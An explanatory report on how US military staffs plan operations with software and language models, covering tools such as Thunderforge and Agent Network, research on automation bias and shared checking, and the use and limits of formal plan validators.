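# Accountability and Verification When Commanders and Software Plan Military Operations Together

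## How military plans are made and where software enters

Operational planning is the staff work that turns a strategic aim into an executable plan for forces, movement, supply and targets across a campaign or major operation. In the United States military, a commander decides on the plan and signs it, but staff officers with specialties such as intelligence, operations and logistics do most of the work. They gather the facts, develop the options and write the order. Staffs exist because one person cannot take in all the information such a decision needs, as a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, points out.

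Planning software is any program that drafts, schedules, scores or checks parts of a plan. Staffs have used it for decades to store deployment data and schedule ships and aircraft. In the mid-2020s the Pentagon also began buying language models for its headquarters. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can draft options and orders.

### The seven planning steps

Army doctrine for brigades and joint doctrine for theatres of war set out much the same seven planning steps. A hypothetical brigade of about 4,000 soldiers and 90 tanks illustrates them. Its division has ordered it to move 150 kilometres and seize a river crossing within three days.

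The first step in the process, receipt of the mission, is mostly about allocating time. The brigade's executive officer, who is second in command and runs the staff, counts the hours left before the move. By an Army rule of thumb, the brigade keeps a third of those hours for its own planning and leaves the rest to its battalions. The commander gives initial guidance, and the staff sends the battalions a warning order so they can start preparing.

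In mission analysis, the staff goes through the division's order and lists the tasks it requires. Some are explicit, such as seizing the crossing, and others are implied, such as bridging a canal that lies across the route. Each staff section also keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated account of the facts and assumptions in its field. The logistics officer's estimate covers the fuel on hand, the rate at which the tanks burn it and the number of tanker trucks. The staff briefs the results to the commander, who approves a short mission statement and tells the planners what their options should achieve.

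Software helps here with the volume of documents, since a language model can extract the tasks from a long order in seconds. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) described a similar tool at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole military. Specialists there built it during the 2026 campaign against Iran. It sorted through hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables and summarised those that were relevant to base access or permission to fly over other countries.

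The staff then develops courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, and compares them before the commander chooses one. The brigade's planners might draft one march along the main road, which is quick but easy for the enemy to foresee, and another that leaves the road for the last 60 kilometres and crosses open country. Each option needs a schedule of which battalion uses which road at what hour, a refuelling plan, and a list of proposed targets on the far bank, which the intelligence and artillery officers put together.

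More software enters at this step than at any other. Scheduling programs time the movement of columns. Other programs search intelligence feeds and propose entries for the target list, but each entry still has to pass target validation. This step confirms that the target is still what the records show and may lawfully be attacked. Language models can sketch whole options, and in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base software did so in under a minute. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took an experimental tool of this kind, COA-GPT, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. According to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an article from the military's own news service, DVIDS, the tool generates and compares options, and leaders can direct it by drawing on a shared map.

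Course-of-action analysis is a wargame in which the staff plays through each option on a map in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy, and the executive officer usually runs the session. The staff notes where each option breaks down, such as at a junction where two battalions arrive at once or a refuelling halt within range of enemy artillery. Simulation programs can repeat the game far more often than people can.

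The staff then compares the surviving options by scoring them against criteria such as speed and risk, and recommends one. A spreadsheet can calculate the scores, and a language model can write the argument for them. The commander decides how much risk to take and whether to approve the recommendation, change it or have the planners start again.

Finally the staff writes the order, with a main text and annexes on intelligence, movement, fires and supply. Language models can draft these too. Once the commander signs the order, the battalions use it and the brigade's figures to make their own plans, so a wrong number in the supply annex can reach every unit below.

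A theatre plan goes through the same steps on a larger scale. The commander is a four-star officer in charge of a whole region, the Secretary of War (until 2025 the Secretary of Defense) reviews the most important plans, and Transportation Command has to work out whether there are enough ships and aircraft to carry the forces in time. Tadross and Jonker (2026) say in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that such a plan takes two years to write. They work for Scale AI, which sells planning software, so they have a reason to make the present method look slow. But the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has also called joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive", in a solicitation quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*.

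### Databases, optimisers and language models

The programs that staffs use at these steps work in different ways, and errors get into them by different routes.

The oldest planning software consists of databases and rule-based schedulers. For a large deployment, the central file is the time-phased force and deployment data, a table with a row for every unit or load that lists what it is, how much it weighs, where it starts, and where and by what date it must arrive. Programmers write fixed rules that act on the rows. If a brigade's column needs a bridge at 04:00 and another unit has booked it until 05:00, the scheduler flags a conflict. The same input always gives the same output, and a programmer can trace any result to the rule and row that produced it, but the scheduler misses any conflict that no rule covers.

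An optimiser searches for the best plan among all those that satisfy a set of constraints. Suppose the brigade draws fuel from several depots. Let x_ij be the litres that trucks carry from depot i to battalion j, and c_ij the driving time per litre on that route. The optimiser chooses the x_ij that make the total, Σ c_ij x_ij, as small as possible, on two conditions:

- no depot sends out more than its stock: Σ_j x_ij ≤ s_i for every depot i;
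- every battalion receives at least what it needs: Σ_i x_ij ≥ d_j for every battalion j.

For a problem of this form, the program can prove that no better answer exists for the numbers someone entered. If the planner has set the need d_j too low, the plan will deliver too little fuel even though the proof is correct.

A language model generates text a fragment at a time, using patterns learned from very large bodies of writing. It does not need hand-written rules for the task or data in a fixed format, so a planner can give it a division order in ordinary English and get back a list of tasks, three options or a draft annex. However, a fuel figure in that annex may come from a calculation, from the division's order, or merely from what such annexes usually contain, and the reader cannot tell which from the figure alone. Developers reduce this risk by connecting the model to databases, schedulers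 and simulations. These connections also let it work as an agent, a program that carries out a task of several steps for a user. Most of the newest planning software combines a language model with such tools.

### What headquarters were using by late 2026

Units across the US military use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence feeds and support targeting and command. *Written Statement for the Record*, by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026), reported more than 50,000 users in May 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 by September.

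Transportation Command built its wartime planning tools inside Maven. Its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent that specialists made about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, with a target of 24 hours for a first usable version. One produced the commander's morning summary of the past day's movements, including how many had run late, in about 15 seconds. The same work had once taken four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that other tools filled gaps in fuel data and that about half of the 33 are still in use, but it found no second source for Samuelson's count. Unless the fuel tools label their estimates, planners who later use the data cannot tell estimates from measured quantities.

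Thunderforge is the best-known attempt to bring language models into the whole of operational planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead the prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, as Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported. The military wanted a system that could process large volumes of planning material, draft operations plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The Pacific and European commands were to receive it first. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, a Pacific command official said the command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise and was already assessing courses of action with a language model. The command then tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that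 June. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes an early-stage project in which several agents critique a war plan in parallel and flag weaknesses the human planners have missed.

Thunderforge's progress since then is harder to establish because most of the later statements come from Scale AI, the company that sells it. In January 2026, Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) described its planning agents as still in development. In July, Tadross and Long (2026) wrote in *AI Decision Advantage in NATO* that combatant commands had already piloted agentic systems. By autumn, a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promised "real-world results" from the two commands. Together, these statements are evidence of a pilot at two headquarters, but not yet of a finished system in routine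 use.

The advertisement applies the 36 per cent figure to strategic and operational planning time in general. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports a narrower result from tests by a defence research organisation that it does not name. Planning teams in those tests completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The result may well be sound, but mission analysis is only one of seven planning steps, so it does not show that a whole plan takes a third less time.

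Agent Network is newer and broader. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) made it one of seven "pace-setting projects" and assigned it to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The memorandum required a first demonstration by users within six months, and the department announced the launch on 25 June. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but would not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The network is also meant to recommend courses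 of action, but its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, as MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported.

Accounts of Agent Network's progress differ slightly. Stanley told Congress in May that his office had launched all seven projects, yet the June release presented Agent Network's launch as news. The office had probably started the project earlier and made the tools public only in June. The release also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", so development was evidently still under way. The 2026 demonstrations that have been publicly described belong to other programmes. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an overview of the seven projects, describes a Swarm Forge demonstration in January, in which troops in Florida sent four drones at a column of inflatable tanks. It mentions a second Swarm Forge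 event, scheduled for June, but none for Agent Network. COA-GPT appeared at Fort Irwin in an Army laboratory's experiment. The launch does not show that Agent Network's users met the July deadline, though they may have done so out of public view.

Individual offices are also building their own agents. Stanley counted more than 60,000 on the department's general-purpose AI platform by May. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

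### Approving a plan and checking it

The Pentagon and its suppliers describe all these systems in nearly the same way, as software that offers options to a commander who decides. That description identifies who approves a plan but not who verifies it. A commander approves a plan by choosing it and accepting its risks, and can do so in an hour's briefing without recalculating anything. Verification means checking that a plan or one of its inputs is correct, by comparing it with a rule, a calculation or a fact about the world. A planner verifies the brigade's march by confirming that no two units hold the same bridge at the same hour, by recalculating the fuel needed, or by sending someone to see whether the bridge still stands.

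Responsibility is the duty to perform a task, such as checking a fuel estimate, and someone must assign it before the event. Accountability means having to explain how a task was performed, and bear the consequences, after the event. A headquarters can have accountability without responsibility: the commander will answer for a failed march even if nobody was ever assigned to check the fuel. When Scale AI writes that agents propose while humans "own the risk", it makes the humans accountable but assigns no checks to anyone. The Army Research Laboratory lists the effect of generative AI on the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs among the subjects it still has to study.

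The brigade's fuel plan shows what can go wrong. The commander has chosen the march that leaves the road for the last 60 kilometres. To replace the fuel that the tanks burn on the way, the planning software multiplies 90 tanks by 150 kilometres by 5 litres per kilometre, gets 67,500 litres, and books eight tanker trucks of 9,500 litres each. But the tanks burn five litres per kilometre only on roads and ten across open country, so the brigade needs 94,500 litres, or ten trucks. The multiplication is correct and no warning appears. The planner sees a complete supply table and assumes that the software has checked the fuel figures against the route. The software's maker set the road rate as the default and assumed that the planner would correct it for the ground. The commander, given a figure that both the planner and the software appear to support, approves the plan, and the brigade will reach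 the river 18,500 litres short.

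## Why two checkers can catch fewer errors than one

In the brigade's fuel plan, the planner and the software's maker each left the fuel rate for the other to check. This is mutual reliance, in which each party checks less, or not at all, because it expects the other to check.

### How the gap opens

A program's assumptions about its users are decisions by people at the company, often made months before anyone enters a plan. They may appear as a default value, a line in the manual or a clause in the contract. In the fuel example, the developers made the road rate the default and expected planners to correct it, so they did not think a rule comparing the rate with the terrain was worth the time to write and test.

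The planner has some reason to assume that the program would flag a wrong fuel rate, since it has flagged other mistakes before, such as two units booked onto the same bridge. But when no warning appears, the planner can't tell from the screen whether the program compared the rate with the route and found no conflict, or whether nobody ever wrote a rule for that comparison.

Experience then strengthens the belief. Most fuel tables are right, so a planner who recalculates them by hand usually finds no errors and stops checking after a few weeks. Headquarters also write many plans that no unit carries out, and the errors in those plans may never be found. To the company, the lack of complaints looks like evidence that planners are correcting the default.

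A successful trial can create the same misunderstanding. In the 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the software's courses of action scored 97 per cent for viability and the human planners' scored 48 per cent, according to War on the Rocks. But the vendor had first cleaned the spreadsheets and put the written material into a form the software could use. A headquarters that buys such a tool because of this score may expect it to handle raw data, while the vendor expects the headquarters to clean the data first.

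Psychologists have studied for decades how people make mistakes when they rely on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking hard enough for evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the program gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows advice that other information contradicts. Complacency is a related lapse in which people monitor an automated system so loosely that they notice fewer faults than they would doing the job by hand.

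People can also trust a program too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Checkers can come to rely on each other without any bias. A planner who reads in the manual that the program "validates fuel requirements" may reasonably skip the fuel check. Training that planner to be more alert would do little. It would help more if the manual listed what the program compares the fuel figures with.

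### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a planner and a program each catch 80 per cent of the faults in a plan, and their misses are independent, so the program is no more likely to miss a fault the planner missed than any other. Each misses 20 per cent, so 4 per cent of faults escape both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) applies the same calculation to people who each catch 70 per cent, and finds that two would catch 91 per cent and three would catch 97.3 per cent. Cymek adds that people who know someone else is doing the same job are rarely independent in this way.

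The program cannot detect some faults, such as a fuel consumption rate that is wrong for the terrain. If a planner who relies on the program catches only 30 per cent of these faults, 70 per cent get through. A careful planner working without software would have let through 20 per cent.

The program still catches other kinds of fault, so whether the pair does worse overall depends on the mix. Let f be the share of all faults that the program cannot see. The planner, now less careful about everything, misses 70 per cent. The program misses all of the share f and 20 per cent of the rest. The proportion that gets past both is

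0.7 × [f + 0.2 × (1 − f)] = 0.14 + 0.56f.

If the program can detect every kind of fault (f = 0), 14 per cent of faults get through. That is fewer than the careful planner would let through alone, but well above the 4 per cent given by the simple multiplication. If more than about 11 per cent of faults are of kinds the program cannot detect, the pair lets through more than the careful planner would alone. If half are of such kinds, 42 per cent get through.

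Two careful checkers can both miss an error if they rely on the same data. Suppose a route database lists a bridge as able to carry 70 tonnes, but a flood has since reduced its capacity to 40. The program compares the tanks' weight with the listed limit and finds no conflict. The planner then checks the map, but the map takes its figures from the same database, so neither check reveals that the bridge can no longer carry the tanks.

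If a tenth of all faults lie in data that both checkers use, all of those faults get through, along with 4 per cent of the rest, so the pair misses 13.6 per cent of all faults. Adding a third checker of the same quality that reads the same database lowers this only to 10.7 per cent, and adding more cannot lower it below 10 per cent.

Finding such faults takes an independent check, one that uses different data or a different method from the work it examines, so that one error does not affect both. Sending an engineer to look at the bridge is an independent check on it, but asking a second language model to review the annex is not if that model reads the same database. An enemy may also plant the shared error. War on the Rocks warns that decoy formations and spoofed signals could mislead a headquarters without anyone tampering with its software.

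### Why more people may not help

If a headquarters responds by having more officers look at each plan, it may catch fewer errors than it expects. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described why this can happen in a 1985 model called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose N officers could each check a plan. An officer who checks it loses K, perhaps an hour's sleep. If at least one of them checks, everybody gains U, the value of a sound plan, and U is larger than K. An officer who is alone will therefore always check, but in a group, each officer would prefer that somebody else did it.

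The model looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by acting differently. In the equilibrium where all the officers behave alike, each skips the check with probability q. An officer who checks gets U − K for certain. An officer who skips it gets U unless all the others skip it too, which is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every officer would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives

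q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)),

and the chance that nobody checks is q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). If checking costs a tenth of what a sound plan is worth, the results are as follows.

| Officers who could check | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards 10 per cent. The model leaves out a lot, including that real officers talk to each other and care about more than their own sleep. It also applies only while nobody in particular is assigned the check. Once the executive officer assigns it to one captain, that captain is in much the same position as the officer in the first row.

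The dilemma fits people because each of them bears a cost and forms an expectation about what the others will do. A program does neither, and once someone has switched it on, its rules run whether or not a colonel will read the result. A planner working with a program therefore has a simpler choice. A check is worthwhile when p × U is greater than K, where p is the planner's estimate of the chance that an error remains after the program has run. With the same values of K and U as before, a planner who puts p at 5 per cent will skip the check, and one who puts it at 15 per cent will do it. The choice is sound only if the estimate is accurate. The company's engineers can face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves, but they do so while designing the product, long before a particular brigade moves.

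Laboratory experiments confirm that people check less when they share the job, an effect called social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each person had two tasks of their own and also checked an automated process that made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes. Half believed they alone were responsible for the checking. The other half believed that they shared it with a partner at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count. The first group fully checked an average of 112 decisions, and the second group checked 85.

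Counting every decision that at least one partner had checked, the pairs checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each as diligent as those working alone, would together have checked about 137. The experiment measured effort but not missed faults, because the automation never failed.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people who shared the monitoring detected 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and that a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But participants who expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

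The political scientist Scott Sagan has estimated how such losses would affect larger groups. Cymek and colleagues report that, in his calculation, each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. Crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

The strongest evidence that two checkers catch more errors than one comes from Cymek's 2024 experiments. Participants searched noisy images for a letter, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. In one version, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's results, and neither loafed. In the other, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session, and then nine targets appeared unmarked. Second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine on average and people working alone found 3.2,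 a negligible difference. Pairs found 6.1, nearly twice as many.

Cymek suggests that workload may explain why second inspectors kept up their effort in this experiment but slackened badly in an earlier one that also showed them a partner's results. Participants in the earlier experiment had to manage several tasks at once, while these inspectors had only one. A staff officer finishing an order late at night probably works under conditions closer to those of the earlier experiment.

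### Checking after a program

When the other checker is a program, the results are worse in some ways and better in others. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a program that announced events and told them what to do. Out of a hundred events, the program failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the program could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

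Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Their overall score was still higher, at 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7, because the program helped them with the other 88 events. But the overall score weights every event equally, and in a military plan one missed fuel error can matter more than many small improvements.

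The students who made the most errors of both kinds were more likely to agree that the program let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. In mutual reliance, the planner holds a similar belief about the software. However, the students answered after the experiment, so some may have been explaining errors they already suspected.

In a second experiment, Skitka gave the program to 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, and the pairs made no fewer errors. She told some participants that they could verify the program's instructions and others that they must, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt made a measurable difference. Participants who had a short lesson about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but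 the lesson did not help them notice events that the program had missed. These results do not support the standard notice under a chatbot's answers, which tells users to check the output but not what to check it against.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, found a subtler loss of attention. They asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards with red marks that they believed a robot arm had placed around the defects. The marks covered every defect for the first three quarters of the session, and then five defects went unmarked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot.

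The two groups had nevertheless spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about as much of it. Both reported working hard and feeling responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use computer logs to verify that a plan was checked. A log can show that a planner had the supply annex open for ten minutes, but not that the planner was paying enough attention to notice a wrong number.

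When the program or robot missed a fault, people caught it 59 per cent of the time in Skitka's experiment and 66 per cent in the robot experiment, compared with 97 and 85 per cent without help. These drops are large, but smaller than the drop from 80 to 30 per cent in the earlier illustration. If the planner catches 60 per cent of the faults the program misses, the pair does worse than a careful person alone only when the program misses more than 37.5 per cent of all faults.

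Skitka's students found wrong instructions harder to resist and rejected only 35 per cent of them, close to the 30 per cent in the illustration. A faulty fuel table is probably like a wrong instruction, because the planner has to reject a figure that is already on the page.

In the experiment closest to military planning, Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they chose for turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as the case began.

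In one case the program proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who sketched their own. With such small groups, the difference between four and one could easily be due to chance.

Another case gives firmer evidence. In each group given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots accepted a path that passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six others stayed further from the storm. The difference was statistically significant, although the researchers considered both routes reasonable.

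In the Texas case, the task changed how pilots looked at the weather. Pilots who sketched a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the point where it passed the storm, and they then began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on the national map and saw no conflict. The map showed the same forecast that the program had used, so checking the route against it could not reveal an error in the forecast. Laziness does not explain the difference, because nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction before they decided.

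Sketching also led to errors. In a third case, four of the ten sketchers chose a route against the wind that took about eight minutes longer, and several had never looked at the wind data. Removing the software would therefore have replaced one kind of error with another. The pilots liked the system, and one praised it by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility."

### Making one person answer for the check

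If people check less when they can leave the job to someone else, holding one person accountable for checking should help. The effect depends on what that person must answer for and whether being accountable has consequences for them.

In Cymek's 2018 experiments, the prospect of individual feedback was enough to restore normal checking. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified friends and enemies using an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who knew they would be accountable.

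Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots already know they will answer for a flight. The same may be true of commanders, and reminding a commander of their accountability would not give any staff officer a reason to look up the fuel rate.

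It also matters whether people answer for their results or for their methods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Forecasters judged on accuracy became more accurate than those judged on how well they reasoned, but the second group shared its knowledge more effectively.

A headquarters cannot easily copy the first method, because many plans never go into action and a plan can succeed despite a wrong number. But it could test the checkers by planting known errors in practice plans and counting how many they find. Airport security does something similar. Cymek describes in the 2024 paper how scanners insert fake images of weapons among the real bags, so that threats appear often enough that screeners don't stop noticing them.

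### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Most of these participants were students doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or two, so the results may not apply to trained staffs. Two linked surveys tested part of this question with a military task.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

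This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to follow it, but the figures do not measure mistakes, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, so they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and found them less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say their study cannot prove it. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, and those may have been the more interested ones. The members of the public had also taken the test by June 2023, before many people had much experience with chatbots. The result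 is encouraging, but cadets are not yet staff officers, and it does not show that officers with years of service would catch a bad fuel table.

Experience alone does not seem to prevent the problem. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between experience and performance among the pilots in their 1994 study, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours with airlines. Operational crews can develop the same habits, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003, when established practice favoured the system's automated settings.

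Staff officers have some advantages over people in a laboratory experiment. They usually have hours for a decision, not seconds, and they can telephone the depot or ask the division where a figure came from. But they also have other work to do, and they work within a hierarchy. Cymek cites interviews in which hospital staff who double-check each other's medication doses described people skipping the check under time pressure or deferring to a senior colleague. A captain rechecking a figure that the colonel has already briefed may well do the same.

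As planning software improves, it makes fewer errors, but its users may become less likely to catch those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Whether the final plans get better or worse depends on whether the drop in software errors outweighs the decline in users' ability to catch them, and that could differ between kinds of fault.

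None of these experiments used a language model. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations, because the models present false information confidently and can generate false justifications for it. The students in Skitka's experiment could expose a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but a planner who reads a well-argued paragraph in favour of the eastern route has to work out which facts the argument depends on before checking them.

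## What planning software can and cannot check

A program can do part of a planner's checking if someone has first written the rules of the problem in a form the program can test. Researchers in automated planning have built such programs, called plan validators, since the early 2000s.

### Stepping through a convoy plan

A validator needs the plan and the problem in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The standard validator for PDDL is VAL. A PDDL description has two parts (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file defines the types of object, the relationships they can have and the available actions. The task file lists the specific objects, such as trucks and towns, the starting situation and the goal.

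Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. If the state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, the action a is possible when all its preconditions are in s. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the whole goal. Later versions of PDDL added time and quantities, so a state can also include a fuel level.

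The verifier in *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, simulates a plan's actions one by one from the starting state and returns "Invalid" at the first one that cannot happen. If it reaches the end, it checks whether the plan has met the goal.

Suppose a convoy has to carry ammunition from a depot to a camp. Each truck starts with 100 litres of fuel and burns half a litre per kilometre. The road runs 120 kilometres to a junction, then another 100 kilometres to the camp, crossing a river by bridge on this second leg. The action "drive" has three preconditions: the convoy is at the start of the leg, any bridge on the leg is open, and each truck has enough fuel for the distance. The first draft of the plan is to drive to the junction, drive to the camp and unload.

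| Action | Fuel needed per truck | Fuel in tank | Bridge in database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to junction | 60 litres | 100 litres | none on this leg | Passes |
| Drive to camp | 50 litres | 40 litres | open | Fails: 10 litres short |

The validator stops at the second action and reports the shortage. The planner adds a refuelling stop at the junction, which refills the tanks to 100 litres, and runs the check again. The trucks now have enough fuel for the last leg, the database lists the bridge as open, and the convoy unloads at the camp with 50 litres left in each tank, so the validator accepts the plan.

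That morning, however, enemy aircraft destroyed the bridge, and nobody has updated the database. The validator correctly compared the entry "open" with a rule that requires "open". Running it again would give the same result, because that entry is its only information about the river.

The validator would also accept the plan if the task file named the wrong camp, or if nobody had written a rule about how much weight the bridge can carry. It would have passed the brigade's fuel plan if it had used the same fuel rate.

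Planners can reduce the danger from old data by setting a limit on how old it can be. If "drive" also requires a report from the past 12 hours that the bridge is open, a three-day-old entry fails the check. The validator still can't check whether the bridge is standing, but the planner learns that there is no recent report. A similar limit would suit target records, which also go out of date, as the 2026 Minab school strike showed.

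The rules also need checking, and one way is to write them twice. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) rebuilt the possible actions for seven kinds of test problem without reusing their original code, then ran 1,006 saved plans through the new version. None failed. This is good evidence against coding mistakes but weaker evidence against omissions, since the same team wrote both versions. Similarly, if two officers separately encode the same field manual, both versions will lack whatever the manual leaves out.

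### Fluent plans with no test behind them

A language model can write a convoy plan and justify the route in seconds. It may work through the fuel figures, but nothing in its design forces it to reject a plan in which a truck runs out of fuel. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models guarantee neither soundness (that every plan they produce is valid) nor completeness (that they find a plan whenever one exists).

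Debnath and colleagues gave a language model puzzles about stacking blocks, then gradually renamed the terms for relationships between the blocks while leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the ordinary terms to 40 per cent with every term renamed. The model never declined to give a plan, so no refusal would have warned a user that its plans had become less reliable.

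Newer models make far fewer errors. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps.

The results depended on the kind of task. On transport tasks, which most resemble a supply convoy, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of 45 and the best conventional programs solved 33. The tests left out quantities and timing, so they are weak evidence about fuel tables and movement schedules. A conventional planner that cannot solve a task in time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a faulty plan that reads just like its good ones.

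*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame in which a team at the US Army War College asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, for a first recommendation. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The player treated Donovan's recommendation as the result of a check. A validator with a list of the available resources could have rejected the plan before anyone read it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o was by then more than a year old.

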